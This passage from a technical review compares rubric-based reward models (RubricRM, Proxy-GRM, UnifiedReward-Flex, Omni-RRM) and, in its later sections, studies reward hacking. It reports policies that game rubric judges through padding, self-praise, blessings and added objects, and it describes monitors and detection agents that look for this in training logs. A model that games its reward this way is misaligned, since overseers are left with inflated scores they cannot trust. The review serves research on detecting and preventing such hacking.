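Across all six benchmarks and both model sizes, fine-tuning on rubrics beat fine-tuning on labels in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The exception was the 4B model on EditScore's benchmark, which scored 85.4% with labels alone and 83.3% with rubrics. GRPO then raised the rubric model's score to 85.5%, 0.1 points above the label-only model.

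The data alone therefore do not explain RubricRM's results. But the rubric models also had the advantages of reasoning before choosing and learning from Gemini's detailed remarks on each pair of images. Kan and colleagues did not run a fairer control, which would fine-tune a model on Gemini's free-form explanations of the same choices.

Written reasoning does not always help a reward model. *Omni-Reward* trains both a scalar model and a version that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The scalar model was more accurate on six of the seven tasks that both could do, including video generation (72.8% against 62.0%) and image editing (65.7% against 55.6%). The reasoning version was more accurate only on image generation (71.2% against 67.1%).

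Another open question is how much the choice of teacher matters. Kan and colleagues argue that a teacher's biases can affect the criteria but not the winner, which the human label fixes. They compared the rubrics that Gemini, Claude and GPT models wrote for 400 pairs. On average, any two models shared at least one criterion on 91.5% of pairs. Claude's and GPT's rubrics were the most alike, with an average overlap of 0.61. Gemini's overlapped less with Claude's (0.54) and least with GPT's (0.45), and Gemini and GPT shared no criterion on 16.5% of pairs. RubricRM's teacher was Gemini, whose rubrics were the least typical of the three. Nobody knows whether this affects RubricRM's accuracy, because Kan and colleagues did not train a model on the other teachers' rubrics.

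### Testing the rubric on a second model

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, reward the rubric as well as the verdict. Their model, Proxy-GRM, compares two text answers to a question about an image. It has about seven billion parameters and writes a rubric, an assessment and a verdict, in that order. A second model, the proxy, then receives the question, the image, both answers and the rubric, but not the assessment or the verdict. The proxy also has to choose the better answer. The reward is

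$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5 \, r_{\text{format}}$$

The first two terms are each 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The last is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted output earns 2.5 if both models choose correctly, 0.5 if only one does and −1.5 if neither does. A correct verdict therefore earns only a fifth of the full reward if its rubric leads the proxy to the wrong choice.

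A rubric that does not inform a model's decision is unlikely to help another model reach the same decision. In one test, the worse answer described people unloading and moving items, which the image did not show. A version of the model trained without a proxy wrote a generic rubric that hardly penalised invented actions, and picked the worse answer. The version trained with a proxy wrote a rubric that explicitly discouraged invented actions, and chose correctly.

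However, factors other than rubric quality can affect the test result. The proxy receives both answers and may choose correctly whatever the rubric contains. Proxy-GRM also receives both answers before it writes the rubric, so it can tailor a criterion to the answer it already favors and thereby reveal its verdict to the proxy. Rubric-ARM, the text method, prevents this tailoring by withholding the responses from its rubric generator.

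Qiu and colleagues trained two proxies. They fine-tuned the first on 5,000 examples of a larger model applying a rubric. For the second, they took the first and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples, rewarding only correct verdicts. They then used each to train Proxy-GRM:

| How they trained Proxy-GRM | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
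| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 85.2% | 79.4% |
| GRPO without a proxy | 72.2% | 85.3% | 80.6% or 82.9% |
| GRPO with the reinforcement-trained proxy | 73.4% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with the fine-tuned proxy | 75.2% | 85.6% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned proxy added three points on the first benchmark and almost nothing on the second. For the third, the paper gives two scores for training without a proxy. The results by category add up to the lower score and imply that the test has 170 questions, so the proxy's gain would be about four questions.

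More training made a proxy less useful. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model rewarded only for correct verdicts can learn to reach them without following the rubric faithfully. A proxy is useful only if bad rubrics lead it to wrong verdicts, since otherwise those rubrics get credit they don't deserve. The same pattern appeared when they used two versions of an older reward model, UnifiedReward, as proxies. The fine-tuned version led to a score of 75.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 73.1% for the reinforcement-trained version.

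This explanation is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by giving both proxies deliberately bad rubrics. When they fine-tuned a proxy on 10,000 examples instead of 5,000, Proxy-GRM scored 73.2%, about the same as with the reinforcement-trained proxy. Extra training of either kind may therefore have lowered the score, or the 5,000-example run may have scored well by chance.

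Using several proxies at once left the model worse than before GRPO. Even the best combination scored 62.7%, down from 69.5%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting signals from the proxies.

Two other models scored higher on VL-RewardBench with Proxy-GRM's rubrics than with their own. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 43.3% to 66.8%, and the fine-tuned UnifiedReward rose from 63.6% to 69.9%. With rubrics from the version of Proxy-GRM trained without a proxy, they scored 66.4% and 67.8%. The proxy therefore added only 0.4 and 2.1 points, and most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. UnifiedReward scored 66.1% with no rubric, so its own rubrics made it worse.

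### Adaptive criteria without weights

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex, a model that compares two generated images or videos. "Personalized" means adapted to the prompt, not to the user. For images, the model always uses three categories: match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes criteria to suit the prompt within each category, and it can add another category. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction". The model names a winner in each category and then an overall winner, but does not give any weights.

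Without weights, it can be hard to tell why one output won. One prompt for a video of a woman pouring water required that the "camera remains still". In video 1 the camera tilted and panned, while in video 2 it stayed still. On match to the prompt, the model scored the videos on four criteria:

| Criterion | Video 1 | Video 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Still camera | 1 | 9 |
| Pouring | 9 | 1 |
| Subject and setting | 6 | 4 |
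| Anatomy | 7 | 3 |

Video 1 won the category, as it would if every criterion counted equally (23 points to 17). Video 2 would win if the still-camera criterion counted more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. An explicit weight would let a developer see and change this choice. Video 1 would probably still have won overall, because it also won the other two categories.

UnifiedReward-Flex was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate GPT-5.2's evaluations of 45,000 image pairs and 45,000 video pairs. GPT-5.2, unlike RubricRM's teacher, did not see the human labels. The second stage used those labels for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. The model wrote two evaluations of each pair. If only one evaluation picked the human choice, it counted as better. If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with the better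 reasoning, and people checked its decisions.

| Model | Images: GenAI-Bench | Images: MMRB2 | Video: GenAI-Bench | Video: MJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think (fixed checklist) | 72.3% | 66.0% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Flex, after imitation | 71.5% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Flex, DPO on verdicts only | 72.0% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 70.3% |
| Flex, DPO on verdicts and reasoning | 73.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 72.0% |

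Wang and colleagues started from UnifiedReward-Think. After the imitation stage, their new model already wrote adaptive criteria but scored below the fixed-checklist model on three of the four tests. It scored higher on all four only after DPO. The fixed-checklist model did not get the same extra training, so the table cannot show how much of the final lead comes from adaptive criteria.

Wang and colleagues also used the model to train image and video generators. FLUX.1-dev's score on UniGenBench++, whose prompts they used for training, rose from 59.4 to 74.0, compared with 68.9 when UnifiedReward-Think gave the rewards. The lead on GenEval was smaller (69.6 against 68.2). For the video generator Wan2.1, a measure of movement in the videos rose from 58.6 to 70.8, while training with VideoReward, an older scalar model, lowered it to 41.6.

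For this training, Wang and colleagues did have to choose weights. They based 70% of the training signal on an output's share of wins in the three standard categories and 30% on its share of overall wins. Added categories such as "Narrative & Interaction" affect the signal only through the overall verdict. Removing that verdict lowered the image generator's score only from 74.0 to 73.4, so the added categories seem to have contributed little. Using the overall verdict alone lowered the score to 71.1.

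### Five fixed criteria for images, video and audio

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same five criteria for every prompt: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The model compares two text answers to a question about images, video or audio. It does not judge generated pictures or sound. For each pair, it comments on all five criteria, gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 10 and picks a winner.

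Kong and colleagues used no human labels for training. For each question, a stronger and a weaker model each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro compared the two. A pair was kept only if both labelling models picked the same winner and their scores were similar, which left about 41,000 pairs. The labelling models preferred the weaker model's answer in 2% to 32% of cases, depending on which models wrote the answers, so the stronger model's answer could not be assumed to be better. Four people later checked 300 of the labels, and their majority view matched 83%, so about one label in six may be wrong.

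After fine-tuning on these examples, the model trained with GRPO. Half of the reward depends on matching the reference verdict and scores, a fifth on the format, and the remaining 30% on the comments on the criteria. A simple program scores the comments by checking that there is some text for each of the five criteria and searching for comparison words, such as "better" and "than", that fit the verdict. It does not check whether the comments are true, so an invented error in the losing answer gets the same reward as a real one.

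The comments still seem to help. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 71.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a version trained without them and 61.0% for the untrained model. (The abstract gives the gain over the untrained model as 17.7% "absolute", but it is 10.8 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms.) As in the RubricRM comparison, removing the comments also removed the reasoning before the verdict, so the benefit may not come from the five criteria themselves.

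Training on all three media together may also help. A smaller version scored 65.1% on audio after training on all three and 63.8% after training on audio alone, though the combined training also used more data. The audio test consists of written prompts that a speech synthesiser read aloud, with no background noise or variety of speakers, so it is a weak test of how well the model judges real recordings.

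### What adapts and what the labels cost

The four models differ most in what their final training stage rewards:

| Model | What adapts to the prompt | What the final stage rewards | Source of preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRM | Criteria and weights | Score gaps close to the teacher's | People |
| Proxy-GRM | Criteria and weights | Correct verdicts from the model and from a proxy using its rubric | People and AI models |
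| UnifiedReward-Flex | Criteria and extra categories | Correct verdicts, then reasoning that GPT-5.2 prefers | People, for the final stage |
| Omni-RRM | Only the comments | Verdicts and scores close to the reference, with a comment on each criterion | AI models |

Only Proxy-GRM's reward depends on whether the rubric works when another model uses it. UnifiedReward-Flex's final stage also covers the criteria, but it relies on GPT-5.2's evaluation of the reasoning.

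Direct comparisons are scarce. Kan and colleagues tested RubricRM and UnifiedReward-Flex on the same images, and the larger RubricRM scored 2.8 points higher on MMRB2 and less than one point higher on both versions of GenAI-Bench. RubricRM's explicit weights might explain the difference, but so might its newer base model or different teacher.

Proxy-GRM and Omni-RRM share two tests. On the reasoning questions in VL-RewardBench, Omni-RRM, which uses fixed criteria, scored 67.1% and Proxy-GRM scored 60.3%. On the preference questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Proxy-GRM scored 84.9% and Omni-RRM scored 72.9%. The two teams ran these tests separately, but their scores for a third model, R1-Reward, were within two points of each other. Adaptive criteria have no consistent advantage in these figures. Measuring their effect would require training the same model on the same pairs twice, once with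 fixed criteria and once with adaptive ones, which none of the four papers does.

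## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from pairs of existing outputs. Training is a harder test of a rubric because it keeps changing the policy's outputs in ways that raise the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching rise in quality.

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one it should include. For example, the policy might answer the question about the feverish two-year-old with "watch closely for anything worrying", and the judge might credit this as listing the warning signs. The criterion is sound, so a more accurate judge would catch this error. Another reply might meet every positive criterion but also recommend an ice bath, and the judge would give it full marks because no criterion mentions ice baths. The judge has applied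 the rubric correctly in this case, so only a better rubric would catch the error.

### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs can mislead

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best outputs do most of the damage. They start from a standard result. If training maximises the score r but penalises distance from the original policy π₀, the best possible policy is

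$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and a lower β trains the policy harder toward high scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 1, an answer that scores 1 gains a factor of 1.6 in probability over one that scores 0.5. At β = 0.1, the factor is 148, and almost all of the policy's answers score near the top of the range.

Suppose one faulty scorer ranks the worse half of the original policy's answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, while a second ranks the better half correctly but reverses the worse half. Each orders 75% of random pairs correctly, so they would score the same on a benchmark of such pairs. With β = 1, the formula gives a policy whose answers beat, on average, 56% of the original answers for the first scorer and 57% for the second. With β = 0.1, the figures are 60% and 90%.

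This model overestimates the scorer's accuracy because it assumes that equally good answers get equal scores. In practice, padding can raise an answer's score without improving it, and training then favours the padded version.

Rubrics seem to be less accurate when comparing high-quality answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from prompts alone, then checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences. Agreement was 66.2% on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and 40.3% on pairs from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. Ties counted as mistakes, which probably explains why the second figure is below 50%, but ties are also a problem in GRPO training.

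### When the judge credits criteria that an answer fails

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment to separate the two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with RubricHub's rubrics, using a single judge for the reward. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Only the judges differ, so a gap between the two scores points to the training judge rather than the rubric.

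They ran the training with a weak judge and a strong one. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

When the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the model during training, the score it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of their weight all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

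The measure may exaggerate the increase, because it counts a criterion as newly met whenever the verdict changes from "no" to "yes", and a noisy judge sometimes changes its verdict for no good reason. Once the policy stops improving, these spurious changes make up a larger share of the criteria counted as newly met. The HealthBench results are firmer evidence, because they come from different rubrics and a different judge. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

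This difference would have been hard to predict from the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, using a score out of 100 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the strong-judge runs.

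The undeserved credits, 53,447 in all, fall into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might accept a dose without the required daily maximum.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as general remarks about medicine for a criterion on dosing by weight.

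GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also changed little during training. The weak judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors as the strong judge, but more often. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should remove some of the errors in the first group, whichever judge a developer uses.

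### When the rubric leaves something out

Even with the strong judge, training produced answers that looked worse when they were compared without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare the trained medical model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. After training, the model's answers were 2.8 times as long, and they scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

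The 78.4% depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five rated qualities, conciseness and relevance, also count against padding. Judges without these instructions might have preferred the original less often. HealthBench scores rose during the same training run, so whether the model improved depends on the measure used. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that rubric training lowered scores on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which makes it harder to attribute the whole result to the wording of one prompt.

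The rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance (76.1% and 22.5%), which may be why its scores rose while judges without a rubric rated the answers as getting worse.

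It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could mislead. Some machine-written criteria also reward clutter directly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Although the rubric asks for brevity, one criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a third requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each.

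Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims as they met more of the criteria that reward additions. This is a correlation. The researchers did not retrain the model with a rubric that gave errors more weight, which would test whether the rubric's imbalance causes the decline in accuracy.

### Hacking with a known cause

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the problem by adding a bias of their own. They model a judge's score as true quality plus the effects of its biases plus noise. Their training reward imitates this with two separate parts:

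$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \, b$$

The reward is J_clean + αb, where J_clean is an ordinary rubric score and α is a weight, usually 0.5. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature, and b is 1 if the answer has it and 0 otherwise. If the feature is self-praise, a boastful answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 and beats a modest answer with a clean score of 0.6. The clean judge may have biases too, but the researchers can see exactly how much of the reward comes from the added bias.

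In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with four features it could learn to exploit: particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The policy never learned to exploit blessings in the instruction task or the fixed format in the health task, probably because it hardly ever produced them by chance.

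The damage also appeared on other tests. Training without the added bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The score rose only to 43.2 with a bonus for blessings and 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, so these biases cancelled most of the benefit of training.

Hacking began at very different times. Wang, Hao and colleagues date it to the step at which two things are true: the gap between the biased and clean scores has passed a threshold, and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent result. They compare this date with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones:

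| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

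Within each task, features with higher odds ratios start becoming more common earlier in training. If good answers already tend to contain a feature, training makes it more common even before the bonus has much effect. The pattern is plausible, but there are only three cases per task.

Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the fixed format, which was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

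The last column of the table comes from an AI agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It receives each step's prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the split between the clean score and the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a possible shortcut, writes code to count it, and estimates the step at which it began to spread. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, while general coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a slightly boastful answer looks harmless without earlier ones for comparison. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run also had only one strong added bias, and a real judge's mixture of weaker biases would probably be harder to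 spot.

### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

The most direct defence is a better judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the drop in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell, and even in science the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

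Stronger judges also cost more. Yang, Guo and colleagues put the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, and the judge has to grade every answer in a training run. It is cheaper to have a strong judge grade a sample of answers now and then, and to stop training when the scores it gives peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

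$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[ \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric}) \big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's own score kept rising to the end. In all four main runs, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

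In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. The difference is small by this measure. Δ also cannot detect anything the rubric omits, because it measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric.

### Criteria from excellent answers

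Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to make rubrics more accurate near the top of the score range. They collect answers to each prompt from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the two highest. GPT-4.1 then compares these two and uses a difference between them to add a criterion or sharpen an existing one. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. As the process repeats, it focuses on answers that the rubric still can't separate.

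They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different versions of this process. The win rates below are for medical prompts against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner. The last column gives agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs from the stronger model:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
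| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from an excellent model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

A pair of answers from an excellent model helped more than a pair from a good one, which supports the argument about the top of the range. Using answers from several models helped further, even though agreement on strong pairs fell slightly, so that agreement does not fully predict the result of training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which could inflate the win rates, but the results on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, are in the same direction.

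In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining with varied excellent answers delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

### Removing criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric unchanged but uses only part of it at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a new random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, since GRPO's comparisons within a group would otherwise be meaningless. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

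The idea is to make narrow shortcuts unreliable. Suppose two answers each lead a rival by 4 points, one because it meets a single criterion of weight 4 and the other because it meets four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 points 88% of the time. In general, if criterion k has weight w_k, the two answers' marks on it differ by d_k, and f is the chance of removal, the variance of the lead is

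$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

Dropout adds the most noise when a response's lead depends on one heavy criterion. A policy that relies on one trick therefore gets a noisier signal than one that improves broadly. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. Dropout also makes the signal noisier when the heavy criterion is the most important one, such as the warning signs in the fever rubric.

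They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
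| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline in five of the six cases. But in every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late score with it. A developer who can check progress with a strong judge and stop at the peak would do better than one who keeps training with dropout, so dropout is most useful when the developer doesn't know where the peak is.

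The medical gains are also uncertain, because almost every figure comes from a single run. Yang, Guo and colleagues did repeat the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The largest model's seven-point gain in science is harder to explain by chance.

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score to 27.7%, possibly because too little of the rubric was left. A method that instead gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ scored 27.0%, also below the 28.2% from ordinary training. This may be because the policy's answers differ most on the criteria it is learning to exploit.

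Dropout also works poorly when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria test the same thing, a 50% dropout rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six cases. However, the largest gain is measured against the weak repeat run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and Block Dropout 25.1%.

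### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before the policy can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate model checks that the defect is real and serious.
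3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The judge confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has not damaged the other criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer says Paris. The attacker writes that Paris is the capital of France, which is in Asia. The repaired rubric catches this mistake, but an answer could add countless other false statements, and a criterion against one of them doesn't catch the rest.

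RubricArmor counts an attack as successful whenever the judge gives full marks to a bad answer, whether because the rubric omitted something or because the judge misread a criterion. It can therefore find both kinds of failure, but it can only respond by rewriting the rubric.

Rubrics from this process picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine sets of preference pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers (71.7%), and when it wrote answers without trying to include a defect (72.8%). The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain does not come from longer checklists.

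Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics led to the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With Qwen2.5-7B, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics led to a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0% against 39.6%) on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. After a correction for length, RubricArmor was ahead by 33.6% to 31.9%. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less hacking, which is fair because they compare trained policies and do not track the training score against an independent measure of quality. The advantage might instead come from better criteria.

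### Evidence from image generation

Direct evidence of rubric hacking in image generation is scarce, and most documented cases involve other kinds of reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of the image generator Janus-Pro, each with a different reward: a human-preference model, an object detector, a model that checks images against prompts, and a combination of the first two. The preference model led to oversaturated colours, and the object detector led to simple scenes centred on objects. All four versions produced structural flaws such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets, and combining two rewards helped only partly.

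Kao and colleagues suggest that explicit rubrics reduce this kind of hacking. Their example is an image from a generator trained on the scalar reward model HPSv3. The image is attractive and gets a high HPSv3 score but misses details of the prompt, and their AutoRubric-T2I rules detect those failures. The example shows that a rubric can catch a scalar model's mistake, but not whether a generator trained against the rubric would learn to exploit its gaps. Training on their rules also gave better results than training on HPSv3 on the benchmarks described earlier, but that could be because the rules are a more accurate reward, not because they are harder to exploit.

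The closest direct test comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 real user prompts. They trained one version using only a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt about whether the requested objects, attributes and styles were present. On 1,000 other prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred this version to the original FLUX.2-dev only 36.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 preferred it 36.7% of the time. These results are for the best of five checkpoints. The images had lost detail and some of the requested style and scenery.

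The lost detail is consistent with an omission, since the checklist did not cover detail. But the checklist did cover style, so the missing style may mean that the judge also gave undeserved credit. The experiment does not separate these two causes the way the panel did for text. Misperception alone can derail training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a 2026 robotics paper, trained a simulated robot on a vision-language model's verdicts. The predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

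Adding a scalar preference model to the checklist raised FLUX.2-dev's win rate to between 53.7% and 58.9%, depending on the preference model and the judge. It also revealed another shortcut, in which an extra object makes a requested item easier for the judge to recognise, much as extra text helps an answer meet more criteria. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse on the table.

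Ban and colleagues responded with questions about unwanted additions. These questions discouraged harmless background detail when applied to every prompt, and left one picture with a flat white background. The team then used them only when the user seemed to want a strict reading, which raised the win rate by 0.4 to 7.4 points over the checklist and preference model alone.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two common faults: unrequested, garbled text, and photographic realism in place of a requested illustration style. They wrote a detector for each. Rewarding images for passing the detectors worked badly, with win rates of 52.6% and 41.9% for the two preference models, with Gemini as judge. Using the detectors only to cancel the preference model's positive reward for a faulty image gave 63.5% and 57.1%. This was no better overall than training without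 detectors (64.2% and 58.1%), although the version with detectors won more comparisons because its text was clean. Averaging the weights of the two trained models gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%.

Other developers combine rubrics with different rewards. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a rubric only for how well an image matches its prompt and has separate models for aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. Hong and colleagues add a single yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic flaws, in effect a one-item rubric. They refined its wording on about 200 images. On 202 pairs, the resulting score was higher for the cleaner image 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the human-preference model. Adding this score to that model's reward raised the trained generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

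Human votes support the mixed approach of Ban and colleagues. Their final version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points over the original on Arena, a website where users compare images without knowing which model made them. That gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original, somewhat less than the 66% it won with Gemini as the judge.
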